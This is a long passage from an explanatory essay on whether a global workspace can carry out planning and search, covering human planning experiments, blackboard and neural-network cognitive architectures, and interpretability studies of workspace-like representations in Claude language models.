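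Pruning saves effort but can hide a good plan. Suppose a person can lose 70 on the first move and then gain 140, for a total of 70, or take a safe pair of moves that adds up to zero. Someone who works through both plans takes the loss. Now suppose she stops at a large loss 80 per cent of the time. In a model of this kind, she continues with probability 0.2, so on average she values the first plan at

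−70 + (0.2 × 140) = −42.

She prefers the safe plan. The 80 per cent is an invented figure, but Huys and colleagues found people making this kind of mistake. People kept pruning even when it cost them a lot of money, and the effect was not just a general dislike of losses. Those with more signs of low mood, within the normal range, pruned more.

This is good evidence for three of the four parts of search. People generated candidate moves, evaluated their outcomes and used those evaluations to decide which sequences to abandon. The experiment does not demonstrate the fourth part, a replaceable goal, because the goal was always to earn the most money, even though the starting box and the number of moves changed between trials. People also did not always control their search in ways that served this goal. They stopped evaluating a sequence almost by reflex when they reached a large loss, even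 when continuing would have earned them more.

### How far ahead players look

In 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues measured planning in a more complex task, a two-player board game. Players take turns placing pieces on any free square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has too many positions for anyone to memorise, but it is simple enough for researchers to fit a detailed model to each player's moves.

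The model scores a position by its features, such as two or three of a player's pieces in a line with room for more. It lists possible moves, drops those that score much worse than the best, and simulates the opponent's reply to the most promising one. It uses the new scores to update which line of play looks best, and repeats the process before choosing a move. It sometimes leaves out a feature of the board, which leads to humanlike mistakes.

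The researchers checked the model against people's moves, response times and eye movements. They found that players looked further ahead as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and among more than a million people who played on their phones. Better players also overlooked fewer features. Improvement therefore did not come only from learning to recognise good positions at a glance.

As in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, the model includes candidates, evaluation and control. Its success is strong evidence that players do something like all three, since a model without lookahead would have trouble explaining the pattern of gains. But the goal was always four in a row, and the features that the model scores are useful because they lead to that goal. To test whether the goal can be replaced, researchers could suddenly tell experienced players to avoid four in a row. If the players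 searched as deeply as before and quickly revalued the features, they would be using the same machinery for a new goal. If they had to relearn how to look ahead, their search would be a specialised skill.

Neither experiment shows that the search takes place in the workspace. Both rely on inferences from people's choices, which could be the same if a specialist process did the planning and broadcast only the best move. Van Opheusden's model examines one line at a time because the researchers built it that way, and a system that examined several lines in parallel might choose similar moves. Eye movements give some information about the order of the search, though people also move their eyes without being aware of it.

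In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues claimed that people can weigh several options without awareness. Participants read descriptions of four cars and then either thought about them for four minutes or solved anagrams. When each car had 12 attributes, the people who had solved anagrams chose better. In his lecture slides, Dehaene objects that everyone had read the descriptions consciously and that some people could have kept thinking about the cars during the anagrams. A later study suggested that the difference arose because deliberating made choices worse than deciding immediately, not because distraction improved them. Dehaene still allows that intuition may be good at weighing many attributes at once. If so, part of the evaluation would happen outside the workspace, but a search several moves deep would still need some way to connect each step to the next.

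### Deliberate reasoning as a chain of automatic processes

In a 2019 essay, Sotala argued that slow, deliberate reasoning uses the same automatic processes as fast intuition and differs only in chaining them together through working memory, which holds a few items for a short time.

According to *Book Summary*, Dehaene compares consciousness to a production system, a computer program with a working memory and a set of rules of the form "if this is in memory, do that". When several rules match, the program selects one. That rule changes what is in memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. A person with no single rule for multiplying 12 by 13 might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, which then triggers the rule for adding another 12 and gives 156.

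Such a system could have all four parts of search, mostly in the specialists. The goal would be an item in memory. Some rules would propose options when they detected the goal, and others would compare an option with the goal and mark it as good or bad. Replacing the goal would change which rules matched, so the system could use the same set of rules to think about dinner or about the landlord.

The account is weakest in explaining how the system selects a rule. People learn in school which step comes next in a multiplication, but someone who has two days to find housing for thirteen people has no such procedure. Dozens of rules could match, and most would not help. If the system follows the strongest habit, it will often fail at new problems. If it selects the rule most likely to help with the goal, it is already evaluating options against that goal, and the account has not explained this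 evaluation, which is the part of search that most needed explaining.

Sotala could reply that selecting a rule can itself be a slow chain of further rules. In Soar, a computer architecture based on production rules, when the rules don't settle what to do next, the system treats the choice as a new problem and applies its rules to that. This shows that the account is possible, but not that human brains work this way. Goal neglect is also hard for this account to explain, because the neglected rule seems to match but does not fire. If it doesn't fire because stronger rules win, the selection process again determines whether the person pursues her goal.

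### Conscious images and unconscious decisions

In *The Centered Mind* (2015), the philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that a workspace broadcasts contents but argues that only sensory contents can enter it, including what a person sees and hears, mental pictures and inner speech. Concepts can come attached to these contents, so that a person hears a sentence in her head as meaning something. Her beliefs, goals and decisions never become conscious themselves, but they compete to direct her attention and so determine which images appear.

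Suppose the woman in the kitchen says to herself, "I'll make the lasagne." Carruthers regards this as imagined speech, though most people would call it a conscious decision. An unconscious decision may have caused the sentence, or other processes may interpret the sentence and then produce a decision. She mistakes the sentence for the decision because she interprets her own inner speech as automatically as she would her friend's voice on the phone.

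Images still matter to planning on this view. A person can picture a heavy dish in a full oven, and unconscious processes will react to the picture much as they would to the real thing. The person may experience this reaction as a feeling that the plan is bad. The workspace would display candidate plans and some results of evaluation, while the goal, the evaluation itself and the control of the search would stay outside it. The sense of a single reasoner would come from interpreting a series of images as one reasoner's work.

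Sackur and Dehaene's results are compatible with this view, since the workspace could carry the sum as an inner voice saying "six" while unconscious intentions determine that a comparison should follow. The frontal patients who could state a rule but not follow it fit even better, because on this view a person would be able to put a goal into words without having that goal.

But if a concept can enter the workspace attached to an image, it is hard to see why a decision can't. The inner sentence about the lasagne reaches the processes for memory, planning and action. If it makes the woman stop considering other dishes and look for the pasta, it does what a decision should do. Carruthers answers that a real decision settles the matter directly, while the sentence works only with the help of unconscious states, such as a wish to do what she has told herself she will do. This standard is very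 high, because almost every mental state needs others to have an effect. An unconscious decision to make lasagne would also depend on her memory of where the pasta is. The philosopher Keith Frankish has defended the opposite view, that conscious reasoning can be real reasoning even though unconscious attitudes make it effective.

Brain recordings might help decide between them. Researchers could give people a new goal on each trial, varying the words used for each goal, and look for a pattern of activity that depended on the goal but not on the words. If this pattern ignited and spread as the pattern for a noticed vowel does, the workspace would be carrying more than a sensory image. If only the pattern for the words ignited, while the goal still guided choices from outside the workspace, Carruthers would have much better evidence for his account.

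## Computational models: routing contents or searching for plans

Nobody knows where the brain stores a person's goal while she pursues it. In a computer model, the designer has to decide where to put the goal, what compares options with it, and what happens when an option fails. Models can't show that the brain works the same way, but they can show what a workspace needs before it can search.

### Blackboard programs

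The workspace idea came from artificial intelligence. In *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, Baars (2005) credits Allen Newell and his co-workers with showing that many knowledge sources sharing a "blackboard" could solve problems that none could solve alone.

The best-known early program of this kind was Hearsay-II, which a team at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. Its blackboard was a shared data structure with several levels, from short segments of sound up to whole phrases. Separate modules, called knowledge sources, read entries at one level and wrote new ones at another. For example, one module proposed words that fitted a series of syllables, while another proposed words that could grammatically come next. Every proposal had a credibility rating, which other modules could change. The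 program often started from a few words it had recognised with confidence and extended its interpretation in both directions.

So far this is like Baars's account of the ice-cream rhyme, but Hearsay-II also had a scheduler. Many knowledge sources were usually ready to act at once, so the scheduler prioritized the waiting actions by how useful each was likely to be and ran the top one. The program therefore had candidates, an evaluation and control. It searched, but always for the best interpretation of a sentence, so nobody could have given it a different kind of goal.

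In 1985, Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed treating the scheduler's decision as a problem in its own right. Her architecture has a separate blackboard for control. Some knowledge sources write partial solutions on the ordinary blackboard, while others use the control blackboard to record the current strategy and the part of the problem to work on next. A simple scheduler then chooses the action that best fits those entries.

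One of her programs planned errands. Suppose the strategy on its control blackboard is to place the most urgent errands first, and this leaves no time for the others. While the program is still searching, a control knowledge source can replace that strategy with one of grouping errands by neighbourhood, and the same scheduler will then choose different actions.

Hayes-Roth's two-blackboard design also raises a question about felt unity. If the brain used one blackboard for thoughts about errands and another for thoughts about how to plan them, a person would not have a single workspace. But people can think "I should do the urgent ones first" in the same stream of thought as the errands themselves, so at least some control information seems to use the same workspace as everything else. Hayes-Roth's architecture instead has a single scheduler, which chooses one action at a time, either to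 work on the errands or to work on how to plan them.

### Making a target from 3, 4 and 2

A small arithmetic puzzle can show what each feature added to a workspace achieves. The task is to reach a target number by combining 3, 4 and 2, each used once, through addition, subtraction or multiplication. A specialist for each operation proposes moves, and the workspace broadcasts the result of the winning move. Each of the nine possible first moves leaves two numbers, which can be combined in three ways. If subtraction always takes the smaller number from the larger, the resulting 27 calculations reach 13 different targets.

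Model A ranks moves by a fixed habit, putting multiplication before addition and larger numbers before smaller ones. It therefore multiplies 4 by 3, broadcasts 12, adds 2 and broadcasts 14. Each step uses the previous result, so Model A can chain operations through a workspace. It looks like a good problem solver if the target happens to be 14, but it also produces 14 when the target is 10.

Model B also broadcasts the target, and it ranks each move by

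|result − target|,

the distance between the result and the target. These are its four most promising first moves for a target of 10:

| First move | Result | Distance from 14 | Distance from 10 | Possible final results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 14, 10, 24 |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11, 5, 24 |
| 4 + 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 9, 5, 14 |
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 10, 2, 24 |

With a target of 14, Model B makes 12 and then adds 2. With a target of 10, the results 12 and 8 tie. Model B can reach 10 from 12 by subtracting 2, but if it chooses 8, the closest it can get is 11, and it has to return to the original numbers and try another move. It therefore needs a record of where it started and what it has already tried.

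Going back matters even more when the evaluation is a poor guide. The only way to make 20 is to add 3 and 2, then multiply by 4. But the first result, 5, is further from 20 than the results of the five other first moves (12, 8, 7, and 6 in two ways), so Model B finds the answer only after abandoning all five.

In both models, the specialists supply the candidates. Model A also ranks them, but its ranking doesn't depend on the target. Model B adds a replaceable goal (the target) and an evaluation (the distance to the target). To control the search, it tries the best move next, goes back when it gets stuck and stops when it reaches the target. An observer could not tell the two models apart by watching them make 14, so showing that a system reaches one goal is weak evidence that it searches. Changing the target would test whether it does.

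Model B also needs more than a workspace that holds one item. Some process must have both numbers to compute the distance between 12 and 10. If the 12 replaces the target in the workspace, the specialists must have stored the target when they received it. The target would then resemble one of Baars's goal contexts, which guide thought without staying conscious.

### Finding what is relevant

The puzzle has only nine first moves, but almost anything a person knows might help with a real problem. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding the relevant part the frame problem. (In artificial intelligence, the name originally meant a narrower problem about how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged.)

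Dennett illustrated the frame problem with a robot that has to fetch an object from a room with a bomb in it. The object and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build a second robot, designed to work out all the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that the walls won't change colour, and is starting on a proof about the turning of the wagon's wheels, when the bomb explodes. They build a third robot and tell it to ignore irrelevant consequences. It is still listing the things it should ignore when the bomb goes off.

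A person has too many beliefs to check them all each time she makes a decision, even one as simple as whether to take an umbrella. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this problem might put the most interesting kinds of thinking beyond the reach of cognitive science. His main example was analogy, which can connect any two subjects.

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, reply that a large number of beliefs is not a problem in itself. A search engine finds pages among billions in a fraction of a second because it uses an index instead of reading them one by one. The brain probably has no such index, but it has a great many specialist processes that work in parallel. They therefore propose that the workspace broadcasts its current content and each specialist determines how relevant its own information is, so no central process has to search for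 relevant information.

Their example is an inkblot that looks like an elephant. As they understand Fodor, a central process would check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In a workspace system, a specialist that responds to elephant shapes is active all the time. When the blot appears, this specialist produces a strong bid, wins access to the workspace and broadcasts its result.

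Checking memories in parallel could save a lot of time. A central process that checked a million memories at ten per second would need about 28 hours. A million specialists working at the same speed, each checking one memory, would finish in a tenth of a second. The system would still have to find the strongest bid, but it could compare bids in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A million bids would need only about 20 rounds, because each round halves the number left.

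Shanahan and Baars support the proposal with computer models of analogy. One model, MAC/FAC, applies a quick, crude test to every stored memory, then carefully compares the best few with the present situation. With enough parallel hardware, the time this takes does not grow with the number of memories. They admit that MAC/FAC would suit other parallel designs equally well. They think another model, LISA, fits a workspace more closely. In LISA, statements about the present situation become active one at a time in a small working memory, and everything in long-term memory responds to each in parallel. LISA also has some of the same difficulties with unnatural analogies as people do.

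This explains well how a system could produce candidates from a huge store of knowledge, but it explains less fully how the system would select the relevant ones. If the workspace broadcasts only the numbers 3, 4 and 2, the multiplication specialist has no basis for ranking 12 above or below 8 without the target. Specialists that respond only to the current content will produce whatever is most strongly associated with it, as Model A does. The proposal works for problem-solving if the specialists also have the goal, which a broadcast could provide.

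The bids must also be comparable. Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could rate its own relevance with a number, and the highest number would win. But a process that always rated itself highly would dominate the workspace, so something has to correct its ratings from experience.

Relevance is harder still to detect when it depends on a combination of facts. A specialist that tracks which objects rest on which could respond to the plan to pull the wagon by reporting that the bomb would come along. But if no specialist connects these facts, the plan and the memory that the bomb is on the wagon might each seem harmless. Shanahan and Baars accept that a consequence can be relevant even if none of the beliefs behind it looks relevant. They rightly point out that people miss many such consequences too, but this doesn't explain how people find the ones they do. Several broadcasts in a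 row might bring the right facts together, but the system would still have to choose which fact to broadcast first, which is again a problem of control.

### Instructions are not goals

Several models focus on a simpler kind of control, in which a system must connect the right processes for a task it already knows how to do. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) simulated about 20,000 neurons with 46 million connections. Sensory neurons send signals to a router of the kind that Marti and colleagues use to explain dual-task delays. Separate task-setting neurons excite only the router neurons that connect the relevant stimuli to the right responses. When the researchers removed the connections from the senses to the task-setting neurons, a stimulus still caused strong sensory activity, but the network did not respond.

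The groups of task-setting neurons inhibit one another, so only one task can control the router at a time. The network therefore produces the psychological refractory period, and it produces the attentional blink when another stimulus masks the later target. With the mask, it responded correctly to the later target in 49 of 100 trials when the targets were 50 milliseconds apart, and in 90 when they were 500 milliseconds apart.

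Zylberberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why a router of this kind would handle one task at a time. First, some tasks need different responses to the same stimulus, so two active tasks could conflict. Second, the brain probably represents each connection between a stimulus and a response as a pattern across many shared neurons, and two such patterns active at once would mix and produce wrong responses. The simulated router instead has a separate group of neurons for every pair of stimulus and response, so it would need 10,000 groups for 100 stimuli and 100 responses. The second reason is similar to Musslick and Cohen's explanation of the bottleneck, except that the patterns that mix are the settings for the tasks themselves.

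An instruction such as "press left for a high tone" specifies what to do, whereas a goal such as "make 10" specifies only the result, so the system has to find the actions. Since the router doesn't compute the consequences of a response, it is closer to Model A with a switch for changing habits than to Model B.

### Programs made of neurons

*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes extending this competition from responses to mental steps. Groups of neurons stand for the rules of a production system, the kind of program Dehaene compares consciousness to. The groups accumulate evidence in parallel until one reaches its threshold and ignites. The winning rule can start a movement, shift attention or change what is in memory, and the altered memory affects the next competition. Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds.

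They illustrate it with a task in which a person watches three patches of moving dots. The direction of the dots in the middle patch indicates whether the upper or lower patch is relevant, and the direction of the dots in the relevant patch indicates where to look. When the rule for the middle patch wins, it changes the memory neurons, which strengthen the signals from the relevant patch. The result of one decision determines what information the next decision uses.

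Memory in this scheme also holds goals and expected outcomes, which favour rules that are likely to lead to reward. Rewards strengthen whichever rule was useful, making it more likely to win in a similar situation later. The system can then pursue several goals, but learning this way may not be enough for a new one. A system that had practised the number puzzle could learn to start with 4 × 3 when the target was 10 and with 3 + 2 when it was 20. These rules amount to a habit for each goal, and they would be useless if someone replaced the numbers with 5, 7 and 2. To handle targets it had never practised, the system would need other rules that worked out results and compared them with the target. Zylberberg and colleagues leave open how the brain learns sequences of rules, and whether its programs can contain other programs, as a search for a route contains searches for parts of the route.

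The same group later built a small working example, described in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013). The network can count from any starting number to any final number within its range. One group of neurons, called a pointer, stands for the current count, and another stands for the final number. A pointer stores its number by briefly strengthening its connections to the neurons for that number, which then don't have to stay active. To recover the number, the network activates the pointer and lets the number neurons compete until only one wins.

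Suppose the network is counting from 3 to 7. After each step it activates both pointers. The neurons' threshold is set so that one input is not enough to make them fire. When the count is 5, the neurons for 5 and the neurons for 7 each receive one input and stay silent. When the count reaches 7, both pointers excite the same neurons, which fire, and the counting stops.

This network has a replaceable goal and a test that compares the present state with it. But the test only distinguishes "finished" from "not finished", and the counter has only one possible move, so it makes no choices. The network also shows that a goal can control a process without occupying the workspace, because the final number stays in silent connections until the network uses it. Zylberberg and colleagues set every connection by hand and apply the same design to a puzzle about rearranging blocks.

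Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen wanted a network to learn the sequence. Their network adds two numbers by counting up from one of them. To work out 3 + 2, it puts the 3 into the workspace, sends it twice through a module that adds one, and sends the 5 to the output. If a sum is above 9, it keeps only the last digit. The router receives the number to add and has to learn when to open the path to each module.

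When the researchers designed the modules by hand, the router learned to give the right answer every time. In another version, the modules learned from pictures of handwritten digits, and the network answered 90 per cent of test problems correctly. The researchers then left some numbers out of the training and compared the simpler version of their network with two standard designs, a recurrent network called an LSTM and a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The workspace network did better in every condition but one, in which the networks learned to add the numbers 1 to 7 and then had to add 8.

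The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the workspace network started with a perfect module for adding one, while the others had to learn addition from scratch. But the result does show the benefit of chaining, since a network that has learned to repeat the same operation can add numbers it has not practised. The workspace network's response time grew in proportion to the number it had to add, while the others answered at once.

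The router does not receive the contents of the workspace, so it would not correct the mistake if the module failed to add one on some step. The 2013 counter would keep going until the numbers matched. The version for handwritten digits also often kept adding after it had produced the answer. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest that a future router could use the workspace's contents. That would be a start towards control based on evaluation, but the network would still need a measure of which results were better.

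### A robot that tries actions in its imagination

Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, added evaluation and a simple form of backtracking. He built a simulated robot with almost 40,000 artificial neurons, in a world with a green, a red and a blue cylinder. The robot's camera had such a narrow field of view that it could show only the cylinder directly ahead.

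In the run he describes, the robot sees the green cylinder, and two groups of motor neurons become active, one for turning right and one for turning left. Turning right has the stronger initial support, so a purely reactive robot would turn right. But another part of the network blocks each action until support for it reaches a threshold. Meanwhile, the image of the green cylinder enters the workspace and goes to areas that have learned what each action leads to. These areas predict that turning right will reveal the red cylinder.

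The predicted picture of the red cylinder enters the workspace and activates "punish" neurons, which reduce the support for turning right. Turning left is now the stronger option. The network puts the picture of the green cylinder back into the workspace and predicts that turning left will bring the blue cylinder into view. This activates "reward" neurons, support for turning left passes the threshold, and the robot turns left. The whole process took about 17 seconds on a computer of the time.

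Here the system generates options, predicts their results, evaluates them and drops a bad one without trying it in the world. This is simple planning, but the system's goal is hard to change. A training script taught the network that blue is good and red is bad, and where each turn would lead. To make the robot look for the red cylinder, someone would have to retrain it or add a signal that reversed the roles of the colours. Shanahan says the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans and has only "a very crude form of backtracking". In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, he calls it very small and simple.

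He also compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and says it should not be thought of as a unit that stores or processes information. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, chooses between competing activity patterns. The reward and punish neurons belong to a model of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. A visual memory keeps the original picture so that the robot can start again.

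Unlike the robot, a network that Dehaene and Changeux published in 1997 has a goal that can be replaced. It solves the Tower of London, a three-bead puzzle that many patients with frontal damage find difficult. The network receives the target arrangement as an input. It has one level for the hand's movements, another for moving a bead between places, and a third for plans that combine several moves. An evaluation system signals whether the network is getting closer to the target, and the network replaces a plan that works badly. When the researchers disabled the level for plans, the network could still solve problems in which every bead went straight to its final place, but not problems that needed a detour.

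This network has all four parts of search, but only for beads. Dehaene and Changeux built it a year before they and Kerszberg published their workspace simulation of the Stroop task. That model did not include the planning machinery, so they already had separate models for making information available and for finding a plan.

### General rules, and subproblems when the rules run out

Soar and ACT-R are cognitive architectures, fixed sets of mechanisms for modelling many kinds of thinking. Both are production systems.

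Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, can settle the tie in the number puzzle because it treats a choice its rules leave open as a subproblem. It can try making 12 and making 8 in a copy of the situation, find that only 12 leads to 10, and return to the main problem with a preference for 12. It also saves this result as a new rule, so it won't have to look ahead when the same tie recurs. Baars expects something similar when a specialist takes over a problem the workspace has solved.

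Soar comes as close as any of these systems to a general search that can be applied to different problems. It can work on numbers, beads or routes if it has rules that describe the possible moves and what counts as success. But its working memory has no small fixed capacity. While Soar works on a subproblem, it can keep the main problem in memory, and the subproblem can have subproblems of its own. A workspace that held one item, or four, would have to keep most of this somewhere else. Soar shows that rules and a shared memory are enough for general search, but not that they would be enough if the memory were as small as the workspace.

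ACT-R, from John Anderson and his colleagues, is closer to the workspace in this respect. It has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and the current goal, and each makes only a small amount of information available at a time. Many rules may match this information, but only one can run at a time. In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg and colleagues point out that this is similar to the neuronal workspace, where many processes also compete in parallel and only one wins. A rule in ACT-R takes about 50 milliseconds, so several could run in succession during the router's delay of roughly 300 milliseconds.

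When several of ACT-R's rules match, the architecture favours the one with the highest utility, a number that rises when the rule has led to reward. This is again a learned preference, so it may be a bad guide to an unfamiliar goal. ACT-R will search if a modeller writes rules that compare the present state with the goal and look for a move that reduces the difference, but with other rules it will follow a fixed procedure. Because the architecture allows both, a successful model of a person solving a puzzle is evidence for the particular rules as much as for the architecture.

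### A competition without an executive

The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum developed the Conscious Turing Machine as a simple mathematical version of Baars's theory. It has a very large number of processors, a short-term memory that holds one small chunk of information, and no central executive. Each processor submits a chunk with a weight that indicates its importance. The chunks compete in pairs up a tree, and the final winner goes to the short-term memory, which broadcasts it to every processor.

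In one version of the competition, a chunk's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength of all the chunks. Suppose three chunks have strengths of 6, 3 and 1. The 6 meets the 3 and wins with a probability of 6/9. The winner carries forward the combined strength of 9 against the remaining chunk, so the chance that the 6 wins overall is

6/9 × 9/10 = 0.6,

which is 6 out of a total of 10. The order of the matches makes no difference, and even weak chunks sometimes win.

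This shows that a purely local competition can be fair without a judge who examines all the chunks, but it doesn't show where the weights come from. If the multiplication processor gives every product a high weight, the machine will act like Model A. If the processors set their weights according to how close each result is to the target, it will act more like Model B. One processor could even contain a complete search program and submit only the answer. The Blums' definition allows all of these, so a machine without a central executive may or may not search.

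### Does the whole system search?

A natural conclusion is that the workspace alone does not search but the whole system can, with the specialists and control included. The models that come closest to general search put their parts in these places:

| System | Goal | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes-Roth's architecture | Ordinary and control blackboards | Ratings of possible actions | Control knowledge sources and scheduler |
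| Tower of London network | Target arrangement, as an input | Evaluation system | Plan level |
| Shanahan's robot | Fixed by training | Reward and punish neurons | Action selection and return to the original picture |
| Soar | Working memory | Rules and look-ahead | Choice of moves and subproblems |

The shared medium doesn't evaluate options by itself in any of these systems. This claim about the workspace could have been false, because the brain might have had a central process that received every option, compared it with the goal and broadcast the result. Shanahan and Baars reject such a process when they say that a workspace system has no central processes with special powers.

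The conclusion is also less secure if the competition counts as part of the workspace. In Model B, each specialist has already worked out how close its result is to the target, so the competition only has to find the strongest bid. In the human Turing machine, the neurons that store the goal act directly on the competition between rules, so some of the weighing of options against the goal happens in the same process that decides what ignites. If the brain works this way, whether the workspace is more than a coordinator would depend on whether the term "workspace" includes the competition. If it does, the workspace takes part in evaluation, though it relies on other processes to work out what the options would lead to.

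The other half of the conclusion, that the whole system searches, needs a separate test. One specialist might do all the searching, as a navigation specialist could with A*, while the workspace only delivers the destination to it and broadcasts the resulting route. The whole system would then search only in the sense that one part of it does.

An experimenter could distinguish these cases by blocking the broadcasts. If the subtraction specialist in Model B never receives the 12, the model can't reach 10 that way, even though every specialist still works. In Shanahan's robot, the predicted pictures would no longer reach the neurons that evaluate them. Both systems search as a whole, because the broadcasts connect parts of the search in different places. By contrast, a navigation specialist that received its destination before the block would still find the route.

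The four parts can thus be in different places and still look like the work of one reasoner. Shanahan and Baars say that a series of snapshots of the workspace would show a meaningful progression, with each state related to the one before. The robot's snapshots show a green cylinder, a red one, the green one again and then a blue one. Someone who saw only these might suppose that a single reasoner had considered turning right, rejected that and decided to turn left. A person who is aware only of what her own workspace contains would be in much the same position.

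## Workspace-like representations in language models

Shanahan built a workspace into his robot. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for one in language models, which nobody had designed to have a workspace. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and its designers do not decide how it represents what it has read. Experimenters can find a concept in the middle of the model's computation, replace it with another and let the computation continue, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts.

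Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They confirmed key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used Claude Opus 4.6 for some analyses.

### Words a model is ready to say

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn reads the list and adds to it. The list at the last layer determines the next token. The numbers in the middle layers have no obvious meaning, so Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to translate them into words.

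The method measures how a tiny change in the list at one layer would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers compute

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h),

where h is the list at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Combining J with the model's own last step, which turns h_final into a score for every token, gives each token a direction. A change to h in the direction for "spider" makes the model readier to say "spider".

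Averaging across texts helps separate a concept from its use in any one text. In a question about legs, a change towards "spider" may also make "eight" more likely. This won't happen in most other texts, so the average mostly removes "eight" and keeps "spider".

J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for what a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. The lens starts to show meaningful words a little over a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the token the model is about to write.

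The lens selects representations that the model is ready to put into words, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. The important results are those where the model uses a concept it never mentions, because a counterpart of felt unity has to do more than produce reports.

### Changing an unspoken step

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in its middle layers although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the list and left everything else unchanged. For example, 5 units of "spider" and none of "ant" would become none of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After the swap, the model answered 6.

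In 50 questions of this kind, these swaps changed the answer to fit the new concept 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in the two larger models. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly.

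The researchers also found representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the new concept from getting back into J-space.

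To test for broadcasting, they made the same swap of "France" for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to match China. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present, as number words were. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space or the lens uses the wrong direction for them.

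*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) contains three commentaries that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. He reproduced a weak effect of swaps on the model's reports, and effects on multilingual tasks. In two-step factual questions, however, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, that the model represents similarly. The evidence for an unspoken intermediate step is therefore much stronger for the Claude models than for Qwen.

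### Writing Spanish while answering "French"

Baars expects practised tasks to run without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues tested something similar by giving Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapping "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave "bonjour" instead of "hola" as the word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and could still tell that the passage contained a sentence in French. The results were similar across eight passages.

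The word "Spanish" appeared in J-space in all these tasks, including those the swap did not affect. The model can therefore do a task by another route even when the relevant content is in the candidate workspace, so finding content there does not show that the model is using it.

In another test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of regular length, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. While it did this, J-space contained no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model could also use the number without saying it, which is good evidence that J-space does more than prepare reports. When asked for the first letter of the number, it normally answered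 F, but after the swap it answered S.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest word directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a passage, but it got much worse on translation, analogies and writing sonnets. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held the intermediate results.

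This looks like the division workspace theory predicts between flexible and automatic processing, but the boundary is partly a matter of definition. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic for a language model if it does not need J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need J-space. They admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need it.

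### Twenty-five words, six items, one or two ideas

In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. That seems a lot for a workspace, but many of them belong to the same idea. When the input was only "shark", for example, J-space contained "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine".

To count how many separate items were present at once, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at any point across the middle layers, however long the list became, and only one or two were present in a single layer. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not read yet, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animals disappeared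 almost immediately.

Earlier versions of the theory did not specify what could belong to a single content, and these results help address that gap. Related words enter and leave J-space together, while unrelated words displace one another, so an experimenter can measure what forms a unit. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache suggest that J-space may be best understood as holding a single "state of mind", or a context in Baars's sense.

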